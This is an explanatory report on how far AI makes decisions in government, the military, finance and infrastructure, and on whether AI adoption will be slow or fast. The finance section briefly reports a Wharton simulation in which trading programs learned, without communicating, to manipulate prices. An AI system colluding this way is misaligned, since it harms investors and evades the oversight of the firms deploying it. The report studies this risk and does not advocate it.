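Records of how agencies use AI may not exist. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains when AI prompts and outputs count as federal records. Agencies need not keep those that employees create for "personal convenience" (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) warns that an agency that creates no records of its AI use effectively protects its decisions from oversight. Even existing records can be hard to get. According to *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won't Say How* (Elliott, 2026), the housing department withheld documents about DOGE's use of AI, partly by citing a legal privilege that doesn't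 exist. Democracy Forward, an advocacy group, has sued that department and three other agencies for similar records.

### The canceled humanities grants

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities canceled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. A lawsuit revealed that DOGE staff had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel. They asked it to say, in fewer than 120 characters, whether each grant involved diversity, equity and inclusion. CBS News reported that they did not read the applications. The agency's acting chair signed the notices, but the court found that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over the choice of grants, according to SDNY Blog.

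It is less clear how much ChatGPT decided. It labelled an anthology of fiction by Soviet Jewish writers a diversity project, and officials relied on such labels. But officials spared only about 40 of the grants made under President Biden, so they would probably have cancelled most of those grants whatever ChatGPT had answered. ChatGPT seems in part to have supplied reasons for a choice that people had already made.

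In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination, but McMahon rejected the argument and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", as Collins (2026) reports in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the agency had begun to restore the grants by the end of June. A chatbot could label the grants in an afternoon, but the ruling came more than a year after the cancellation notices went out.

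### Legal brakes

The duty to give reasons is probably the strongest legal limit on AI in American rulemaking. A court can overturn a rule if the agency failed to connect the evidence to its conclusion. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labor organization, expects trouble when an agency can't explain how an AI system reached its result. A contributor to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that companies build most of these systems, so an agency may not know enough about a model to explain it. Another post on the blog cites a court's warning that officials who depend on "severely skewed staff summaries" may fail in their duty to consider comments. A skewed AI summary could presumably cause the same failure. But an AI can also weaken this legal check by writing plausible reasons for a decision it had no part in.

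The law also limits who may decide. American courts have let agencies delegate decisions to their own staff, but not to outsiders without permission from Congress, and they have not yet settled how this applies to AI. Since 2017, Germany's administrative procedure law has allowed fully automated decisions only where a specific law permits them and the official would have no discretion. Across the European Union, people have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so having a person approve the final decision may not be enough to avoid the restriction. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, allows more automated decisions as long as people can contest them and ask for human intervention.

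OMB issued its rules on high-impact AI in April 2025 and had listed no replacement by July 2026. An agency must test a high-impact system and assess its effects before using it, and someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency then has to monitor the system, train the people who operate it and, where appropriate, offer those affected a timely human review and an appeal. It must stop using a system that doesn't comply. The rules call for suitable human oversight, but they don't require a person to approve each decision. They also exempt small pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would hinder critical work.

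Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about risks. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that parts of the Justice Department had not finished their assessments. Around the deadline, some agencies removed the high-impact label from uses on their lists. Agencies with missing paperwork may still have done the tests, but outsiders can't check. The government's personnel office has since told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's list presumes that screening applicants is high-impact if AI is a principal basis for the result, so the label again depends on what counts as a "principal basis".

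Procurement slows agencies down less than it used to. They still have to plan their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, which is a long time in AI. But they can now buy chatbots as ordinary commercial products, and in April 2026 OMB told them to buy more commercial products in general. The government has also changed the conditions it attaches to its purchases. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) concerns whether language models are truthful and politically neutral, which has little to do with whether a person or a model makes the decision.

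### Britain, Estonia and China

Other countries publish less, but what is known looks similar. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in 2023 and found that 37 percent had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes, though that figure is now old. One British tool recommends what immigration officers should do about people facing removal from the country. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 indicate that officers had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one, which would give officers who are short of time a reason to accept.

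Estonia's government is less automated than its reputation suggests. Its justice ministry said in 2022 that it was not developing a "robot judge", despite years of press reports about one. The country uses AI for narrower decisions. Its farm agency analyzes satellite images to check whether farmers have mown their grassland, a condition for some subsidies, and follows up on fields that look unmown. The unemployment fund uses a model to estimate how likely a person is to find work, and its counselors use the estimate to decide who needs more help.

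China has no public inventory comparable to the American one, so the evidence comes from official announcements. In 2018 Shenzhen began using fixed rules to approve some residence permit applications within seconds, without an official. In February 2025 its Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees", built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, to check and draft documents and route residents' requests. Each has a human guardian who is responsible for its work. China's highest court told judges in 2022 that AI must never replace them in deciding cases, however good the technology becomes.

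| Example | Closest arrangement | Who can still change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| StateChat | AI advises | The diplomat who uses it |
| FBI threat sorting | AI advises | Agents, for the threats they reach in time |
| Estonian job-seeker model | AI advises | The counselor |
| Transportation Department's plan for rules | AI drafts, a person signs | Staff who check the draft |
| Humanities grants | AI drafts, a person signs | DOGE staff, and later a court |
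| Futian's digital employees | AI drafts, a person signs | The human guardian |
| British immigration tool | AI drafts, a person signs | Officers, who must explain only a rejection |
| SweetREX, as proposed | AI acts unless vetoed | Staff who object in writing |
| Estonian grassland checks | AI acts, people check some cases | Inspectors, mainly for fields that look unmown |
| Agriculture Department, as Rojas proposes | AI acts, people check samples | Staff who monitor the agents |
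| Shenzhen's instant approvals | AI acts alone, with fixed rules | An official, if the applicant falls outside the rules |

Most of the systems that use modern AI are in the upper half of the table. The system in the last row, like the Nordic systems, follows rules that people wrote. Two of the three systems above it are proposals.

### Finding targets and planning attacks

Armed forces use AI mainly to find targets and plan attacks faster. The American military's Maven Smart System grew out of a 2017 project to recognize objects in drone video. It now puts satellite images, radar and other data on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using such software in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work that took more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those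 figures are right, each person handles about a hundred times as much of the work and probably cannot study every target as closely.

In February 2024 the US military used AI to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the command responsible, told Bloomberg that people checked every suggestion. Moore also said that in the command's tests, AI often did worse than people at proposing the order of attack and the best weapons to use. Models have improved a lot since then. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude to help with the 2026 attack on Venezuela in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro. The public doesn't know what Claude did, which could be anything from translating messages to comparing plans.

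The most disputed case is Israel's Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that it had marked as many as 37,000 people and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. By their account, Lavender made most of the decisions that officers formally approved. The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that analysts consult.

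Machines also decide when to fire in a few narrow situations. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980, can detect an incoming missile, track it and shoot without human approval. A sailor switches on the automatic mode and can stop it, but a missile may leave only seconds to react. Ukrainian drones that follow a target by themselves have less autonomy than the Phalanx if a pilot chose the target first.

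### US policy on autonomous weapons

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, allows the American armed forces to use autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the policy does not require a human in the loop for every use of force. A commander could exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon, and leave the choice of each target to the machine.

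The directive slows development mainly by requiring senior officials to review and approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some defensive systems that people supervise, such as those that protect ships from missiles, don't need this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in an urgent case. OMB still cited the directive as the relevant policy in December 2025, but it is an internal policy that any administration can rewrite without congressional approval.

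National security agencies are under pressure to adopt AI faster. In June 2026 President Trump told them to work more closely with AI companies and to protect the most advanced models from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. Suppliers can resist, as Anthropic did early in 2026 when it refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department then declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Contract terms restrict the department less than a law would, because it can turn to another supplier.

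### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

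The two governments had already made a narrower written commitment in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment covers one rare decision, and it is fairly clear what would break it. Bessent's version covers far more but leaves open what "involved" means. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds is involved, and perhaps so is a sailor who switches on a gun's automatic mode. Neither country could easily check the other's compliance, because a strike looks much the same from outside whether a person or a machine chose the target. According to Axios, the US had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after an earlier summit in September, so officials at least have a forum in which to negotiate a definition.

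## What AI decides in finance and infrastructure

Banks, grid operators and air traffic services automated many fast, repetitive decisions long before language models existed. They use newer kinds of AI mainly to forecast, advise and draft, although banks have gone further than the others.

### How many financial firms let AI act

The most detailed recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it runs with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded to the October 2026 edition and that 86 percent of them use AI, compared with 75 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2022. The regulators caution that the respondents and scope changed between surveys, so these figures are only a rough guide to the trend.

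Only 105 firms completed the full survey, which asked what their AI agents may do.

| What the firm lets some of its agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

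The 2 percent is about two firms. The 46 percent is more informative, because an agent that acts within predefined rules may not need approval for each action. Many of those actions are probably minor, since firms most often used agents for office productivity and coding. At most 9 percent used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within a year.

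The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) counted uses of AI, whereas the new survey counts firms. According to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, 55 percent of uses involved some automated decision-making, and 24 percent of those were semi-autonomous, which is about 13 percent of all uses. Only 2 percent of uses were fully autonomous. Because the surveys count different things, they do not show that autonomy stayed at 2 percent for two years. A firm with one autonomous agent among 200 uses of AI counts fully towards the 2026 figure, but only half a percent of its uses are autonomous. Neither survey weights uses by the number of decisions, so a fraud model that screens a million payments a day counts the same as a tool that sorts mail.

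Figures from elsewhere are less detailed. Machado's *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026) reports that more than 85 percent of the large banks supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB) use AI, but gives no share for autonomous uses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) reports that 52 percent of financial-sector respondents to a worldwide survey had adopted AI agents. More than half of those were only running pilots, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, surveyed authorities in 2025 about how they monitor AI, but did not ask firms what their AI decides.

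### Payments, loans, trades and customers

Fraud detection is the clearest case of AI that acts before anyone approves. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day and one in 10,000 is fraudulent. A model that catches 80 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags one in 1,000 honest payments raises about 10,800 alerts, of which only 800 are real. Checking each alert for five minutes would take staff 900 hours a day, and customers would have to wait at the till. A wrong block is also easy to undo because the customer can confirm the payment, whereas money sent to a thief often can't be recovered.

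People still have some control over how these systems work. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a large bank whose AI agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to stop them. The agent helped to write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20 percent in a year. The bank's analysts approve every rule before it takes effect, but they don't approve each decision to stop a payment under that rule, so one approval can determine the outcome of thousands of cases.

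AI's role in credit decisions depends on the size and type of loan. Several banks use machine learning to approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans. For small-business loans, a tool at another bank extracts figures from financial documents and drafts a credit proposal in 15 minutes, which used to take more than a day. A human approver then decides. The tool extracts data with just over 80 percent accuracy, and an approver who doesn't open the original documents would probably miss many of the errors.

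An insurer in the FSB's report similarly uses AI to draft preliminary assessments. It receives about 4,000 requests for them a month, and its software now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds instead of one to three days. Underwriters review the drafts, which is now the slowest step, so the insurer has a reason to shorten the review.

The law also treats lending more strictly than fraud detection. American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, and the EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

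Older trading software already places orders without human approval, including on the New York Stock Exchange. The FSB found little evidence that anyone uses generative AI for fully autonomous trading, though firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare orders. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that don't let AI decide trades by itself. This restriction presumably applies to newer AI, because the FSB lists high-frequency trading among the current uses of machine learning.

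In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that autonomous agents could also amplify market swings and shortages of cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). One concern is that many agents could respond to the same information at once. In a simulation by researchers at the Wharton School, trading programs learned, without communicating, to respond to each other in ways that manipulated prices. A single firm has too little reason to prevent either problem, since other firms and investors would bear much of the cost.

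The amount that AI decides in compliance and customer service falls between fraud detection and trading. Banks use models to flag suspicious transfers and generative AI to gather evidence and write up the case, but an investigator normally decides whether to report the customer. Chatbots answer routine questions without human approval, and some handle payments and loan requests. Of the British firms that completed the full survey, 16 percent used AI agents for automated messages to customers, and 34 percent either did so or planned to within a year.

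| Activity | What AI commonly does | Whether it acts before a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | Scores payments and stops suspicious ones | Often |
| Card and car loans | Approves or declines standard applications | At some lenders |
| Business loans | Extracts figures and drafts proposals | Rarely |
| Trading | Older models place orders; agents do research | Often for older models, rarely for agents |
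| Compliance | Flags transfers and drafts case reports | For flags, but rarely for the final report |
| Customer service | Answers routine questions | Often |

### Rules for checking a bank's models

Bank regulators expect banks to validate their models, which means checking that they work and finding out where they fail. The current American guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Fed and two other regulators issued in April to replace guidance from 2011. It divides validation into three parts. Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data, then compare its outputs with what happened, and the bank keeps monitoring the model as markets and customers change. Banks generally validate a model before its first use, and the reviewers need enough expertise, independence and standing to force changes.

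This works well for a credit model because reviewers can check its predictions. If the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2 percent chance of default, about 200 should default. If the defaults are independent, chance alone would rarely move that number by more than 30. A total of 260 would therefore be strong evidence that the model underestimates risk or that conditions have changed.

An AI agent often carries out a series of steps instead of making a prediction of this kind. To resolve a customer's complaint, it might read the file, search several databases, write to the customer and issue a refund. The FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them. If each step has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, and errors are independent, an agent completes 300 steps without an error 74 percent of the time. Reviewers who test the steps separately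 could easily miss this cumulative risk, and they can't test every sequence of steps in advance.

The model may also change after the bank has validated it. FSB members warn that a supplier can replace the model underneath an AI system without adequate notice. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with 13 European banks, which avoid a similar problem with their own credit and fraud models by not letting them keep learning after deployment. The banks also said that people could intervene in high-risk decisions and real-time fraud alerts. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that 13 banks are too few to represent the whole sector.

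The American guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must work out suitable controls themselves. The OCC, which supervises national banks, said the regulators planned to ask banks how they use such AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

The guidance is weak even for the models it covers. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The lack of rules could lead cautious banks to wait, but it doesn't stop a less cautious bank from letting an agent make decisions.

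Britain's 2023 principles for banks are technology-neutral and take account of AI, and regulators planned to refine them in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). In the euro area, Machado argued that banks can't deal with AI just by expanding their existing frameworks. He said a bank that can't explain a model's behavior in terms useful for decisions "cannot truly control that model".

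The FSB has proposed practices that fit agents better, though they would be voluntary. A bank could keep agents out of its payment systems, require a second approval for large transactions and investigate staff who accept every recommendation. The FSB also concedes that once a bank has many agents, people can't realistically monitor them in real time, and that doing so may take another AI. People would then have much more control over the agents' limits than over their individual decisions.

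### Power grids

Grid operators rely on fixed automation when decisions must be made faster than people can make them. Protective relays can disconnect a faulty line in about a tenth of a second. On 9 August 2019, after lightning struck a British power line, several generators shut down and the grid's frequency fell from 50 to 48.8 hertz. Relays then cut off about a million customers to save the rest of the system. Engineers had chosen years earlier the frequency at which the relays would act and which areas would lose power first, and nobody approved the disconnection when it happened.

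Machine learning mostly helps operators forecast. Britain's grid operator reported in 2019 that it had improved its solar forecasts by a third. Better forecasts change how much backup power the control room buys, though engineers still make that decision. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a pilot of generative AI that reads equipment outage reports, a job engineers had done by hand.

Engineers at Britain's grid operator used to send instructions to power plants and batteries one at a time, so when time was short it was easier to call on one large gas plant than dozens of batteries. Since December 2023, software has been able to work out instructions for many small units at once, and an engineer can send them together. This is optimization software, not a language model, but it raises the same question about who decides, because an engineer who sends a hundred instructions with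 one command can't have considered each one separately.

No large grid operator appears to let a learned model switch lines or dispatch power plants on its own. Since 2019, RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, has held competitions in which AI agents manage simulated grids. AI has more control over batteries, and companies use automated software to decide when to charge them and at what price to sell the stored power.

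### Air traffic control

Airliners carry a system with fixed rules that can overrule an air traffic controller. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, who had given the opposite instruction. Pilots must now follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. The pilot flies the maneuver that TCAS selects, though some Airbus aircraft can fly it automatically.

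The newer version, ACAS X, shows how regulators can accept a more complicated method. Engineers estimated in advance which advice has the best expected outcome for each combination of aircraft positions and speeds, and stored the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up its advice in the table and doesn't learn, so regulators can test exactly what aircraft will use.

In air traffic control, AI forecasts and advises. Eurocontrol's center in Maastricht, which manages high-altitude traffic over part of northwestern Europe, uses machine learning to predict the routes flights will actually take, which often differ from their flight plans. Supervisors can use these predictions to judge how many controllers they need. The controllers still give aircraft their instructions.

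Even systems that only handle information can be hard to do without. On 28 August 2023, a British flight-planning system received a plan in which two places had the same code. The main system and its backup shut down to avoid passing on bad data. Staff could process only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with about 400 automatically, and the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers.

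### Water systems and nuclear plants

Water utilities have used simple controllers for decades to start a pump when a tank runs low or to adjust a dose of chlorine. Several British companies now use machine learning to spot likely sewer blockages from sensor readings, and send a crew to look. Many utilities have little money or staff for such projects. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small.

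South Bend, Indiana, lets software issue commands to the valves in its sewers. The old sewers carry both sewage and rainwater, and heavy rain made them overflow into the river. Since 2012, a network of sensors and programs has opened and closed valves to hold water back in pipes that have room. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in a case study that overflows had fallen by about 70 percent. The programs allocate spare capacity through a market-like process, but they follow a method that engineers designed and don't have the open-ended abilities of current AI agents.

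Nuclear plants have some of the oldest automatic decision systems and some of the strictest limits on adding new ones. If pressure, temperature or power moves outside a set range, the protection system shuts the reactor down without waiting for an operator. Many plants use four separate channels of sensors and shut down when any two show a reading outside the range, so one faulty sensor can neither cause nor prevent a shutdown.

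AI does mostly office work in nuclear plants. Pacific Gas and Electric has installed a generative AI tool at its Diablo Canyon plant in California to search millions of pages of technical documents. The tool runs on computers at the site and has no connection to the reactor's controls. American rules have long allowed only licensed operators and, in limited cases, trainees to work those controls. These rules leave less room than the law for most office decisions for a machine to act while a person keeps the formal authority.

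### What keeps AI away from the controls

A grid or a reactor can suffer irreversible damage. A bank can correct a wrongly refused payment, but an operator who overloads a transformer may wait a year or more for a new one. In water treatment, a wrong command can make a pump add a poisonous amount of a chemical that is useful at a lower dose. Operators therefore put fixed limits between the software and the equipment, and these limits could also contain an AI system's mistakes.

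Speed is another obstacle. A relay must always act within its time limit, so its slowest response matters more than its average one. A language model may take several seconds to respond, and longer under heavy load or on a harder problem. That is too slow to protect a power line, but usually fast enough to plan the next day's maintenance.

Regulators also want to know exactly what a safety system will do. Developers of conventional software can trace each requirement to particular lines of code and test them. They can't trace requirements this way in a neural network, because its behavior is spread over millions or billions of numbers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, but not systems that keep learning in service.

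Many operators isolate their control networks from the internet. American nuclear plants use devices that physically allow data to flow out of their most sensitive networks but not in. An AI model in the cloud can therefore monitor a plant but cannot send it commands. In December 2025, American, Australian and other cybersecurity agencies advised operators to keep such separation where possible, and not to use language models to make safety decisions for industrial equipment. An operator can get around the isolation by running a model on site, as Diablo Canyon does for documents, but must then handle the model's security and maintenance on its own.

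Liability gives operators another reason to wait. American regulators can fine a company more than $1 million a day for each violation of grid reliability rules. International nuclear conventions generally make a plant's operator liable for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. An operator that lets an AI system act would therefore take on most of the risk, while the supplier would be paid even if the system failed.

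### Whether competition makes the difference

The FSB, the Federal Reserve and Machado all name competition as one reason banks adopt AI or other models, though none measured its effect. The reasoning is plausible, because a bank that approves a loan in minutes can take customers from one that needs a day. Criminals also look for the bank with the weakest controls, so a bank that falls behind its rivals on fraud detection may attract more fraud.

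A grid operator can't lose its customers to a rival, and its regulator may make it pass most savings on to them. Suppose AI would save an operator $10 million a year, of which it could keep $2 million. If the AI also added a one in 1,000 chance each year of a blackout that cost the operator more than $2 billion, the operator would be better off refusing it. A bank that saved the same amount could keep more of it, and most of its errors would cost much less.

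Some evidence within each industry supports this explanation. The FSB says banks are moving fast to build AI into their operations, while clearing houses and other financial infrastructure, which often have few competitors, are still exploring many uses. In Australia, companies that own large batteries compete in a market that sets a new price every five minutes, and the energy regulator has linked a sharp rise in revised bids to automated bidding software. The national grid operator, which has no competitor, still has people in its control room.

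Competition gives a firm a reason to delegate decisions to AI, but it does little where a single error could ruin the firm or the law forbids delegation. Trading firms compete fiercely, yet some of the largest don't let AI agents decide trades. Their caution makes sense if one bad trade can cost more than an agent saves in a year. Some American nuclear plants sell electricity in competitive markets, but the law doesn't let their owners cut costs by replacing licensed operators with AI.

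Monopolies can also automate quickly when they have a reason other than competition. Grid companies installed automatic relays because people can't react in a tenth of a second. South Bend automated its sewers because it was under federal pressure to reduce overflows, and larger pipes and tanks would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator that demands better results can push a monopoly to automate, much as a competitor would.

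## Whether AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

Competition and regulation give some institutions more reason than others to delegate decisions, but all of these institutions can use the same AI models. Researchers disagree about whether those models will take decades or only a few years to change how institutions work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that the change will take decades in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal technology" because they expect it to spread as electricity and the internet did, with large effects that arrive slowly. Their forecast could hold even if AI research keeps advancing.

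### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

AI affects people only once somebody uses it. A model that could judge disability claims perfectly would change nothing for claimants until a company built it into a product and examiners began to rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that AI's effects would arrive slowly even if research sped up enormously.

They also expect people to be cautious about using AI where mistakes have serious consequences. They compiled about 50 cases in which machine learning was used to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers, the type of model behind current chatbots.

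One example is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but University of Michigan researchers checked it on about 38,000 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. It also raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

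Part of the problem was that the developers had trained the tool on records showing whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics. A prescription is an excellent sign of sepsis in old records, because doctors give antibiotics to patients they think have it. But a warning on a ward is most useful before the doctor suspects sepsis, when there is no prescription for the tool to detect.

The sepsis tool is good evidence that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. But hundreds of hospitals had installed it before the Michigan researchers published their results, so it is weaker evidence that safety concerns slow adoption.

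Learning from real use is also slow. The chess program AlphaZero improved by playing against itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where developers could expand their use only as fast as safety allowed. Much of what an organization knows is unwritten, so each one may have to discover for itself where AI helps. Privacy rules also limit how much organizations can share with AI companies.

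### How factories adopted electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining premise is that organizations have to change how they work before a new technology pays off. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul A. David found that electricity did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years afterward.

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, with belts connecting the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work. Workers gained more autonomy, and owners had to hire and train them differently.

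The motors themselves also spread slowly. Their share of factories' mechanical power rose from less than 5 percent in 1899 to about half some two decades later, which implies a takeover time of roughly 30 years.

But the 40-year lag was in productivity gains, and AI can take over decisions much sooner. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little, even though the factory now ran on electricity. Similarly, an agency could have an AI agent decide claims in place of a clerk, yet save almost nothing because the rest of the office stayed the same.

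### How the argument has changed

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied to readers who took "normal" to mean unimportant. They expect AI to have profound effects, but they distinguish deployment, which makes a technology available, from diffusion, which is its spread into use. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model in a day, but that doesn't show how many use it or what for. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day.

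In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. By July 2026, this exception was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Narayanan still doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

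Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than those abilities will. They also want institutions to reform so that bottlenecks such as slow drug trials don't hold back AI's benefits. This version is easier to defend than the original but less useful for planning, because nobody knows when the exception might apply.

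### The case for a faster spread

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, but that the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, sign an expensive contract, connect the tool to its computers and train its staff. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion of a treatment plan needs only a phone, and the hospital may never find out.

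The group cites surveys from 2024 and 2025 that found 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most such use is mundane, even in high-risk professions. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The gap between 12 and 76 percent is so large that the two surveys probably used different questions. Doctors who ask for a second opinion still make the decision, and can lose a malpractice suit if they make it badly.

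Staff who use AI without permission could nevertheless let it make decisions that nobody has formally delegated. If an examiner pastes a claim into a chatbot and copies out its answer, the chatbot has in effect made the decision, although the agency's records show a human one. The tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025 may be an example at the highest level of government. Journalists found that four popular chatbots, when asked how to set tariffs, recommended much the same calculation as the government had used. The government denied using AI but, according to the AI Futures Project, would not say who had done the calculation. The match is some evidence that officials used a chatbot, but they could have thought of such a simple formula themselves.

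AI can also help organizations adopt it. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI model can translate old code, write tests and operate a clerk's existing software. The AI Futures Project expects much more advanced AI to help overcome bureaucratic obstacles too. Narayanan and Kapoor counter that a better model can't remove external limits, such as laws and the need for institutions to coordinate. They seem to be right that AI can't remove these limits without people's consent, but officials who want to change a rule can use AI to draft the new one faster.

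AI may also spread quickly because it mostly replaces labor, so an office needn't wait for a machine to wear out before adopting it. In Peterka's formula for substitution, the growth rate *b* is the saving per unit divided by the investment needed for one more unit of yearly output. Suppose a decision costs $50 when a person makes it and $10 when AI does. If setting up the AI costs $40 for each decision it can handle per year, *b* is 1 and the takeover time is 4.4 years. If testing, retraining and legal work raise the setup cost to $400, the takeover time is 44 years.

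Much of the dispute is about how much money and effort it takes to start using AI. The AI Futures Project thinks a tool as general as a chatbot requires almost none, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the software accounts for only a small part of what is needed.

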